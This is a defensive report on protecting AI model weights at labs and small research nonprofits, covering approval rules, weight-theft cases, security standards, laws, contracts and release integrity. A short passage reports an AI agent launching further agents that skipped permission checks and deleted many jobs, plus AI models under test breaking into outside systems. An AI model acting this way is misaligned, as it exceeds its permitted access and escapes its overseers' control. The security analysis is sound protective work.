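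Anthropic also keeps its weights on other companies' computers. In late 2025 Oliver Habryka argued on LessWrong, the forum he runs, that Anthropic was probably breaking its own security commitments by doing so.

Habryka argued that weights are at most as secure as the companies whose computers hold them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Claude in their data centres. A senior executive at one of them could give a team physical access to those machines, and Habryka thought a competent team could then extract the weights. Under its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic promises protection against corporate espionage. Habryka reasoned that Anthropic probably does not meet the standard if it covers espionage by a cloud provider.

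ASL-3 excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats it covers, and Anthropic defines them by their access to systems that process weights. A cloud technician who maintains those machines arguably fits that definition, in which case Anthropic has not promised to stop him from stealing the weights. An executive who has never logged in to such a machine fits it less well. She would have to order someone else to steal the weights, which looks much more like the corporate espionage that the standard does cover.

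Jason Clinton, a senior security executive at Anthropic, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deploys models, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions for particular providers. He said he could not discuss specific partnerships. His reply answers a suspicion that Anthropic had quietly lowered its standard for some suppliers, but it does not establish whether the protections would prevent theft by a supplier's own leadership. The details needed to determine that are confidential.

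Habryka's scenario, in which a cloud company steals from Anthropic, is fairly unlikely. Amazon and Google have invested billions in Anthropic and earn money from selling Claude, and a cloud company caught stealing from a customer would frighten its other customers. His point about where the control sits is harder to dismiss. A two-person rule works because the system that holds the file won't release it until a second person agrees. The rule constrains everyone who has to go through that system, but someone who controls the underlying machine may be able to take the file without the approver ever seeing a request.

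Each new supplier adds to the risk, and weaker suppliers add more. If a developer uses three cloud companies, each with an independent 1% chance a year of losing the weights, the chance that at least one loses them in a given year is about 3%. Adding a fourth supplier with a 3% chance raises the total to almost 6%, even if the developer's own approval rule stays the same.

The Fireworks break-in is a real example of the same dependence. Customers had placed their models with Fireworks, and attackers got in through a cloud supplier that Fireworks used. A customer's rule requiring two signatures for every copy made in its own office would have had no effect at that supplier.

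### What a second approval can stop

Two-person approval is good at stopping one person from acting alone. Suppose 50 employees can each copy the weights, and each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being willing to steal them. The chance that at least one is willing is about 4.9%. If every copy needs two willing employees, the chance that the group includes them is about 0.12%, roughly 40 times lower.

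Limiting access also helps in this example. If 10 people have access instead of 50, the chance that at least one is willing to steal falls to about 1%, even without an approval rule. A short access list may also be easier to maintain than an approval rule, because it does not depend on anyone's daily attention.

The fortyfold improvement assumes that honest approvers always refuse a bad request. If they approve one request in ten without thinking, the overall risk rises from 0.12% to about 0.6%, and carelessness accounts for about four-fifths of it. A thief can also ask again. If each request has a 10% chance of careless approval, a thief who makes ten separate requests has a 65% chance of getting at least one approved. Approvers therefore need to report refusals to someone who will notice repeated attempts.

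People are often careless because they want to be helpful. The indictment in the Ding case describes a colleague who scanned Ding's badge at a Google building in the United States, making it look as though Ding was at work there when he was in China. The colleague may have thought it a small favour. Approving a colleague's request for file access can feel much the same, particularly under a deadline.

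Collusion is another weakness, because the calculation treats the 50 employees as independent, while a thief can choose whom to approach and bribe. About half of ACFE's fraud cases involved two or more people. The risk of approaching an honest colleague still deters some people, and RAND's higher security levels add vetting to guard against those it doesn't deter.

Approval helps against stolen accounts only if the approver checks with the account's owner, for example by telephone. A request from a hijacked account carries a real colleague's name and may give a plausible reason, so an approver who just clicks a button in the same system probably won't detect it. An attacker who has taken over two accounts can use one to approve the other's request without any honest person seeing it. Requiring several signatures failed to prevent the theft at Bybit because the signers, though honest, all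 trusted the same altered screen.

The table applies the rule to the known cases.

| Case | Would a second person's approval have stopped it? |
|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | Probably not. Meta had already approved the recipients, and the copying happened on their side |
| Miqu, 2024 | Not at Mistral. It might have worked at the customer, if copying the file had required a colleague's agreement |
| Linwei Ding, 2022–2023 | Possibly, if the rule had covered transfers to personal accounts. A rule about reading the documents would have done little against an engineer with a plausible work reason |
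| Contractors and Mythos Preview, 2026 | No. The key let them in without a request to anyone |
| Fireworks AI, 2026 | No. The customers' own rules did not reach the copies that Fireworks held |

That is a poor record, but the comparison is unfair to approvals because the list contains only losses. A theft that an approver refused, or that an employee never attempted because of the rule, leaves no public case. Approvals seem to fail when the loss happens somewhere the owner's approver is not checking, as it did in four of the five cases in the table. These places included a recipient's computer, a supplier's network and a forgotten route into the model.

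Engineers often build ways around access rules because administrators need a way in when the approval system breaks, and automated jobs have to read the weights overnight. Anthropic described one such gap in August. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources, and old instructions led it to start further agents that skipped the usual permission checks. One of them deleted a large number of jobs. No one was monitoring the employee's use of AI or the agents' work, so staff found out from the damage, which an agent would not have caused by copying a file.

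Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have blocked those agents, but its monitoring still does not cover every employee or all work on sensitive clusters. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* and Anthropic also report that AI models under test broke into real outside systems in 2026, so accounts used by software need limits as well as those used by people.

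On this evidence, two-person approval is worth having for copying model weights, which is rarely done, provided the system enforces it and every other route to the file is closed or monitored. It is weak protection by itself. An organisation that has to choose should first reduce the number of people and programs that can read the file, because that leaves fewer opportunities for theft, bribery and the use of stolen passwords.

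Deliberately testing controls could provide much better evidence than waiting to discover thefts. A METR employee spent three weeks in February and March 2026 trying to defeat Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. An organisation can test approvals with less effort by having a trusted employee ask a dozen colleagues, over a few months, to approve access to the weights for a weak reason, then counting how many agree.

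## Which standards suit a research nonprofit

A research nonprofit should choose its security standard according to what it holds. A little-known evaluator that keeps a developer's unreleased weights on a server for a month needs much stricter controls than a famous policy institute with nothing to steal but its money and email.

The first step is to list the assets, which takes an afternoon. Trusted CI, a US project that helps research organisations with cybersecurity, makes listing and classifying assets two of the 16 requirements in its framework. The list for the 12-person nonprofit might have six lines: bank accounts, cloud accounts, staff email, training code, unreleased models and the public copies of released ones. For each line, the nonprofit records who can read the asset, who can change it, and what would happen if a stranger did either.

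### Eight standards compared

Most security standards are meant for organisations of any kind. They cover laptops, passwords and suppliers well, and few of them mention model weights.

| Standard and edition | Main purpose | Effort for a small nonprofit | Outside check | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIS Controls 8.1, Implementation Group 1 | A first set of practical safeguards | A few months, part-time | None needed | Code review, regular log review, two-person approval |
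| NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 | A common way to plan and discuss security | Days to plan, much longer to carry out | None | Specific settings, since it lists outcomes |
| Trusted CI Framework | Running a security programme at a research organisation | Days to set up, then regular time | None needed | Technical controls, which come from another standard |
| Cyber Essentials 3.3 | Protection from common internet attacks | Days to weeks | Yes, every year | Backups, custom software, dishonest staff |
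| SOC 2 Type 2 | Assurance for customers and partners | Many months, plus an accountant's fee | Yes, a detailed report | Any system outside the agreed scope |
| ISO 27001:2022 | Managing security risks systematically | Often most of a year | Yes, a three-year certificate with yearly checks | Any system outside the agreed scope |
| NIST SP 800-171, revision 3 | Keeping US government information confidential | Often a year or more | Depends on the contract | Anything unrelated to that information |
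| RAND levels | Protecting frontier weights from theft | Very high from SL3 upwards | No official scheme | Money, tampering, published models |

The CIS Controls are the best starting point for most research nonprofits. The Center for Internet Security (CIS) divides the 153 safeguards into three groups and tells every organisation to start with the first. That group has 56 safeguards, such as keeping a list of devices, requiring a second login factor and making backups. The second group adds 74 and the third adds 23. The first group requires organisations to collect logs, but only the second requires them to review those logs regularly, so a nonprofit with valuable model weights should start regular reviews before moving to the second group.

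Stocchetti and Boell (2026), in *Visualizing Security Posture by Mapping Frameworks and Tools to the CIS Controls*, count 16 kinds of tool and 10 written policies in the first group. They say this group covers more than 70% of the techniques used in the five main types of attack. Stocchetti works for CIS and Boell sells a related product, so the figure is not independent. They acknowledge that many nonprofits either give security to a general IT person as an extra job or have nobody doing it, and that no such organisation can adopt 56 safeguards on the first day. They recommend starting with the weaknesses that attackers are exploiting now.

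CIS's *The Cost of Cyber Defense* (2025) estimates that commercial tools for the first group should cost less than 20% of an organisation's IT budget. Stocchetti and Boell suggest $5,000 a person as a rough guide to that budget. For the 12-person nonprofit, that means an IT budget of $60,000, with less than $12,000 for the tools. Staff time is extra, and in a small office it will probably cost more than the tools.

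CIS has also adapted the controls to AI in its *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models Companion Guide* (2026), which acknowledges that the controls predate the widespread use of generative AI in organisations. The guide covers text models from training to retirement, including records of where models and datasets came from. In July, CIS (2026) added a spreadsheet for tracking safeguards across language models and AI agents. Both are useful to a nonprofit that lets coding agents use its systems, because many of the new risks they address come from agents with unnecessary permissions.

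In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre's *Cyber Essentials* is a cheap alternative that offers a certificate. The Centre recommends it as a minimum for every organisation. Its five parts are firewalls, secure settings, software updates, control of user accounts and protection from malicious software. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, gives the fee as £320 plus tax for organisations with fewer than 10 employees and £440 plus tax for those with 10 to 49. A more expensive version, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds independent technical testing.

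The rules in NCSC's *Cyber Essentials* (2026) suit the way charities work. The assessment must cover an organisation's cloud services and any personal laptop a trustee uses to read board papers. But the scheme only recommends backups. It also leaves out the custom parts of web applications, so donors can learn little from a certificate about a nonprofit's own code. NCSC reports 92% fewer insurance claims from organisations with these controls, but the controls probably account for only part of that difference, because careful organisations are more likely to adopt them.

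The Trusted CI Framework works well alongside the CIS Controls because it covers who makes decisions. It requires a research organisation to name a security lead, set a security budget, decide who may accept a risk, and adopt a baseline set of controls, which could be the CIS Controls. Trusted CI's *Framework Implementation Guide 2.0* is being released chapter by chapter, with templates and a running example about a research organisation called SasqWATCH.

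NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is more useful for explaining a security plan than for writing one. It sorts security work into six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. A director can use these headings to show a board, for example, that the organisation has spent its whole security budget on protection and has no plan for recovery. Covington's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a draft that applies the framework to AI and ranks the framework's outcomes by priority. The ranking could help a small team decide what to do first.

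SOC 2 and ISO 27001 are mainly worth the expense when a developer or funder requires one. Both examine whether an organisation follows the controls it has chosen, so a small nonprofit could pass with modest protection for its weights. British organisations that need something between Cyber Essentials and ISO 27001 can consider IASME Cyber Assurance. It has 14 themes, and applicants cover only the requirements relevant to them, according to *How do you become cyber certified*, a guide from the accountancy body ICAEW.

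### Which standards deal with weights

Of the eight standards, only the RAND levels are about model weights. The others can still protect weights, but the organisation has to decide for itself to treat weights as sensitive information.

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest link between the two kinds of standard. It recommends NIST's Cybersecurity Framework or a rough equivalent as a general baseline for proprietary or unreleased weights. It also notes that RAND's level SL3 includes SP 800-171 or an equivalent, and that SL4 includes the standards for high-impact systems, meaning government systems whose failure could do severe or catastrophic harm.

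SP 800-171 is only one part of SL3. An evaluator could meet every requirement in it and still lack an insider-threat programme, or software that lets researchers use a model without copying it. If a developer asks an evaluator for "SL3 or SP 800-171", the first option therefore takes considerably more work than the second.

A nonprofit can use as a checklist the 19 controls for model weights that RAND lists separately from its security levels. They include keeping weights on secure servers instead of local devices, encrypting them in storage and in transit, keeping one inventory of models, and checking files with hashes and digital signatures. A competent engineer could put many of these in place within a few weeks. The list does not include two-person approval or an egress limit, so an organisation that holds someone else's frontier weights needs further controls.

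### What the law requires

The main laws on weight security apply to the developers of very large models. Whether a developer has to comply depends on the amount of computation used in training and, in two cases, on revenue.

| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has security duties | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | As amended, much the same group as in California |
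| Duty on weights | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | Publish and follow a framework that covers securing unreleased weights | Publish and follow a similar framework |
| Time to report an incident | Five days for a serious security breach, under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
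| Dates | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |

The EU code is the most specific of the three about weights. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act. Signatories state which attackers they intend to defend against, including insiders. The code lists measures such as a register of every place that holds unreleased weights, encryption, background checks and independent security reviews. A signatory may use other measures if they achieve the same result.

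The code also exempts a model from its security commitment if the model is less capable than one anyone can download. This rule is sensible because such a model is worth little to a thief.

California's law counts stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death or injury, so a developer might not have to report that a foreign agency had quietly stolen its weights. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) adds that it is legally unclear what counts as violating a company's own framework.

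These laws reach very few research nonprofits. A common rule of thumb puts training computation at six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. If the 12-person nonprofit trains its model with 7 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens, that comes to:

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²² operations

The model would need about 120 times as much computation to reach the EU threshold and 1,200 times as much to reach the American ones. At the chip prices assumed earlier, reaching the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations would cost about $14 million, which a large nonprofit with major public funding could afford. It would then need legal advice on whether the Act's exemption for models developed solely for scientific research applies, because releasing a model for anyone to use may take it outside that exemption.

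A nonprofit that crossed the American computing threshold with revenue below $500 million would have some duties in California, such as reporting critical incidents, but would not have to publish a security framework.

### What arrives through contracts

Most nonprofits will face stricter security requirements from a contract than from any law. A developer with a legal duty to protect unreleased weights keeps that duty when it lends a copy to an evaluator, so it will write its own requirements into the agreement.

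Hurel and colleagues list what developers might ask for, including a security assessment before access begins, screening of the evaluator's staff, prompt notice of any breach, accounts that expire automatically, and destruction of data at the end. Charnock and colleagues add non-disclosure agreements and restrictions on wireless connections from outside devices. No international standard for evaluators' access existed when Hurel and colleagues wrote in May 2026, although a voluntary standard called AEF-1 sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. Starting from AEF-1 could shorten the negotiation.

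Two of the possible clauses need particular care. One requires an evaluator to report dangerous abilities within a set number of hours, so someone has to be on call at weekends. The other prohibits logging that would help anyone distil the model. Evaluators have to keep some transcripts to support their findings, so the contract should specify which ones, where they store them and for how long.

A US agency that shares controlled unclassified information, meaning sensitive material that is not classified, usually requires SP 800-171. The Defense Department still uses the second revision, so a nonprofit should check which revision its contract requires before paying for help with the third. Some British government contracts require Cyber Essentials. Private foundations ask for security certificates less often, and a nonprofit can reasonably ask a funder that wants one to pay for it.

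### A policy institute with eight people

The eight-person institute studies AI regulation. It has $1.5 million in the bank, a shared drive of drafts, and confidential notes from interviews with officials and company staff.

The institute should adopt the first CIS group, or Cyber Essentials if it is in Britain. By Stocchetti and Boell's rule of thumb, its IT budget would be about $40,000, so the tools should cost less than $8,000 a year. The operations manager can spend two days a month as security lead, and an outside IT company can set up the laptops. That company will have administrator access to everything, so the institute should check the company's security carefully.

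The institute should also give each of its eight people two hardware security keys, which would defeat most fake login pages and cost about $800 in total, at about $50 each. It should keep interview notes in a separate folder that only the people working on the project can open, and delete notes it no longer needs so that they can't be stolen.

The institute shouldn't get a SOC 2 audit or ISO 27001 certification unless a funder pays for it. It also doesn't need software that monitors outgoing data or a 24-hour network monitoring service. If a developer invites the institute to test an unreleased model, it should work through an account on the developer's system and decline any offer of the weights.

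### An evaluator with 40 people

The 40-person evaluator tests unreleased models for several developers. Its most sensitive assets are login credentials, transcripts, lists of the models' weaknesses, and sometimes a model with its safeguards removed.

The evaluator should work towards the second CIS group, which brings the total to 130 safeguards, and employ a full-time security lead. Staff should use separate laptops or remote desktops, with no personal email on them, for work on unreleased models. Each project should have its own accounts, which expire on the last day of the contract. Charnock and colleagues point out that people who work for several developers can unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. The evaluator should therefore also record who has seen what and avoid assigning the same person to direct competitors in quick succession.

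Whether to pay for SOC 2 depends on what the developers will accept. Suppose five developers each send a yearly security questionnaire that takes 60 hours to answer. At $100 an hour, answering them costs $30,000 a year. If a SOC 2 examination costs $40,000 plus 400 hours of staff time, the total is $80,000, which is more than it would save even if it replaced every questionnaire. The examination is still worthwhile if an important developer refuses access without it. The evaluator should ask which standard its developers prefer before choosing, and should not pay for both SOC 2 and ISO 27001.

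The evaluator's most important decision is whether to hold weights at all, and it should normally refuse to. If a secure room, suitable servers and two specialists cost $600,000 a year, and the evaluator needs full access to a model's internals three times a year, each evaluation costs $200,000. Sending three researchers to the developer's site for a month might cost $30,000 each time. A second copy of the weights would also give thieves another target.

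If an evaluator refuses to hold the weights and tests on the developer's machines instead, the developer may be able to watch the tests, and the evaluator has to trust that it is testing the right model. The evaluator can reduce these problems by keeping its questions private until the test begins and by asking for a hash of the model file. Holding the weights makes sense only if the test is important, the developer's systems cannot run it, and the evaluator can protect the file about as well as the developer does. The evaluator should then keep one copy on one isolated machine and delete it on a date agreed in advance.

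An evaluator that cannot provide that protection should turn the file down, even if the developer is willing to send it. Small organisations may find this hard, since access to weights brings prestige and better research. But the evaluator's business depends on developers' trust, which a single leak could end.

### Who approves what at the evaluator

The table gives rules for five actions. The row on copying weights applies only if the evaluator has accepted a developer's file.

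| Action | Who may request it | Who approves it | Who carries it out | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A payment above $10,000 | The budget holder | The executive director, and the treasurer above $50,000 | The operations manager prepares it and a finance officer releases it | The outside bookkeeper, every month |
| A change to production code | Any engineer | A second engineer who did not write it | The build service, automatically | The security lead checks a sample and every bypass, monthly |
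| A new administrator account | The head of the team that needs it | The security lead | An administrator who will not use the account | The operations manager compares all such accounts with the staff list, monthly |
| A copy of weights to another machine | The project lead | The security lead and the developer's named contact | An infrastructure engineer, through one monitored transfer route | A research manager from another project, the next working day |
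| A public release of a report, dataset or tool | The lead author | The research director, after the developer has checked for confidential material | The communications manager | A researcher from another project compares it with the approved version, the same day |

Nobody should fill two of these roles for the same action. An organisation of 40 people can manage this as long as each approver has a deputy to cover holidays. If the security lead wants to copy weights, the executive director should approve the request in her place. An engineer who asks an AI agent to write code counts as the code's author and cannot approve it.

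Approvers need to see exactly what they are approving. A request to copy weights should include the file's hash, the destination, the reason and the date the copy will be deleted, and the system should block copying to any other destination. The evaluator might copy weights only twice a year, so both approvers can spend an hour on each request and phone the person who made it.

Before a public release, the developer should be able to ask the evaluator to remove only trade secrets or instructions for defeating safeguards, within a fixed number of days. It should not be able to block a finding for being embarrassing. The evaluator should disclose in the published report what kind of material it removed, as METR did in its October 2026 assessment of Anthropic.

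### Emergency access

Approval rules need an exception for emergencies. Suppose the evaluator learns at 2 a.m. on a Saturday that somebody is using a stolen login to access an unreleased model, and the only administrator on call cannot reach the security lead. Letting that administrator act alone would be better than waiting until Monday for approval.

The usual solution is an emergency account that nobody uses for ordinary work. The evaluator can keep the account's hardware key in a sealed envelope in the office safe, with a spare at another site. Any login should immediately alert the executive director, the security lead and one board member, and the session should end automatically after four hours. The administrator then writes a report of what happened by the end of the next working day. Within three days, someone else checks the report against the logs and replaces the account's login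 details.

The emergency account should be able to shut systems down, cancel logins and restore service, but not copy weights, pay a new supplier or erase logs. Almost any real emergency at an evaluator calls for closing access, so an urgent request to move a file should make people more suspicious. If the organisation needs to move weights quickly, for example because a data centre is closing, it usually has enough warning to use the normal procedure.

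The organisation should test its emergency account twice a year, because the key in the safe may have stopped working. If staff use emergency access every week, the normal procedure is too slow and the organisation should fix it.

### A nonprofit that publishes its models

Model theft is a minor concern for the 12-person nonprofit. The greater risk is that somebody will tamper with its public files, which people trust because they carry its name.

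The first CIS group is also a suitable baseline for a research nonprofit. The nonprofit should add a second engineer's review for changes to the main branch and to the scripts that prepare a release. It should also keep unreleased weights on a server that only the three or four people who need them can read. Together these would take perhaps two weeks of one engineer's time.

Integrity needs attention from the moment training ends. A release could go as follows:

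1. The training system writes the final file and records its hash in a log that engineers cannot edit.
2. Researchers test that exact file and put the hash in their results.
3. The research lead and a second person check that the hash in the release request matches the one in the test results, and approve the release.
4. An engineer signs the file with a key on a hardware device, and uploads it from an account used only for releases.
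5. A colleague downloads the public copy on another network and checks the signature and the hash.

Without the second and third steps, the nonprofit could test one file and publish another, either by accident or because somebody had switched them. The fifth step detects changes made during or after the upload.

A hash on the download page gives little protection against an attacker who has taken over the page, because he can replace the hash along with the file. The nonprofit should also publish the hash elsewhere, such as on its own website or in the paper about the model. A signature is better, since the attacker would also need the signing key. But many people never check either, so the nonprofit also has to protect the account that can change the files. Two or three people should have access to that account, using hardware security keys, and any automated program should have access to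 a single model rather than the whole collection.

Some older file formats for model weights can run hidden code on the computer of anyone who opens the file. Safetensors, a newer format, stores only the numbers and a description of them, so a nonprofit should use it where it can.

After release, a small program can download each public model once a week and compare its hash with the recorded one. If they differ, the nonprofit should take the file down, tell users which dates were affected, and restore a clean copy from a backup that the release account cannot change. These measures do not detect flaws that were already in the model when the nonprofit signed it. Reviewing the training data and code is the main defence against such flaws, though an imperfect one.

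The nonprofit can skip SOC 2, hardware that locks weights to approved machines, and tight limits on outbound data transfers. These mainly protect secrecy, which it plans to end when it releases the model. It should reconsider if a model would be trained on confidential medical records or could help someone design a virus. In either case, it should first ask whether to train the model at all, and then whether a larger institution with a secure facility could hold it.

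### What the board should do

To oversee security, a board needs to know who is responsible for it, but doesn't need to understand egress limits. Trusted CI's requirements for leadership involvement, a named lead and a budget are a good minimum. At the eight-person institute, the lead may be the operations manager. At the evaluator, the lead should be a specialist who can speak to the board without the research director present, since she will sometimes have to delay the director's projects.

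AI companies are a poor model for risk governance. Stelling and colleagues scored the published safety frameworks of 12 developers. Seven got zero for involving internal audit, and the median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was also zero. A framework combining the best governance practices from all 12 would have scored 75%, while the median was 20%. They suggest that the gap is so wide partly because good governance rules already exist in other industries and companies can copy them. Nonprofits can copy those rules too. The scores cover only what companies put in their frameworks, so some may do better in practice.

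The board should receive a page on security whenever it receives the accounts, which for many nonprofits is every quarter. The page could report:

- how many people and programs have administrator access, and how many can read unreleased weights
- how many former staff still had a working account a day after they left
- how many approvals somebody refused, and how often anyone used emergency access
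- incidents and near misses, including those at suppliers
- risks the organisation has decided to accept, with the name of the person who accepted each one

Changes in these numbers are more informative than their levels. If the number of people who can read the weights rises from six to 19 in a year, the board should ask why. If no request has been refused in two years, every request may have been reasonable, or the approvers may not be reading them.

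The list of accepted risks is probably the most useful item. An engineer may know that the backup server is badly out of date and assume that the director knows too. Once the director has to sign an entry recording this, she either finds the money to replace the server or explains to the board why she hasn't.

The board also needs evidence from someone who doesn't run the systems. The institute could get Cyber Essentials Plus certification, or hire an outside consultant for a day to restore a backup and look for forgotten accounts. The evaluator should pay for a realistic break-in attempt every year, covering both its office network and the accounts it uses to reach developers' models. The publisher could ask a friendly researcher from another organisation to try to replace a harmless test model on its public page, and see how long its staff take to notice.
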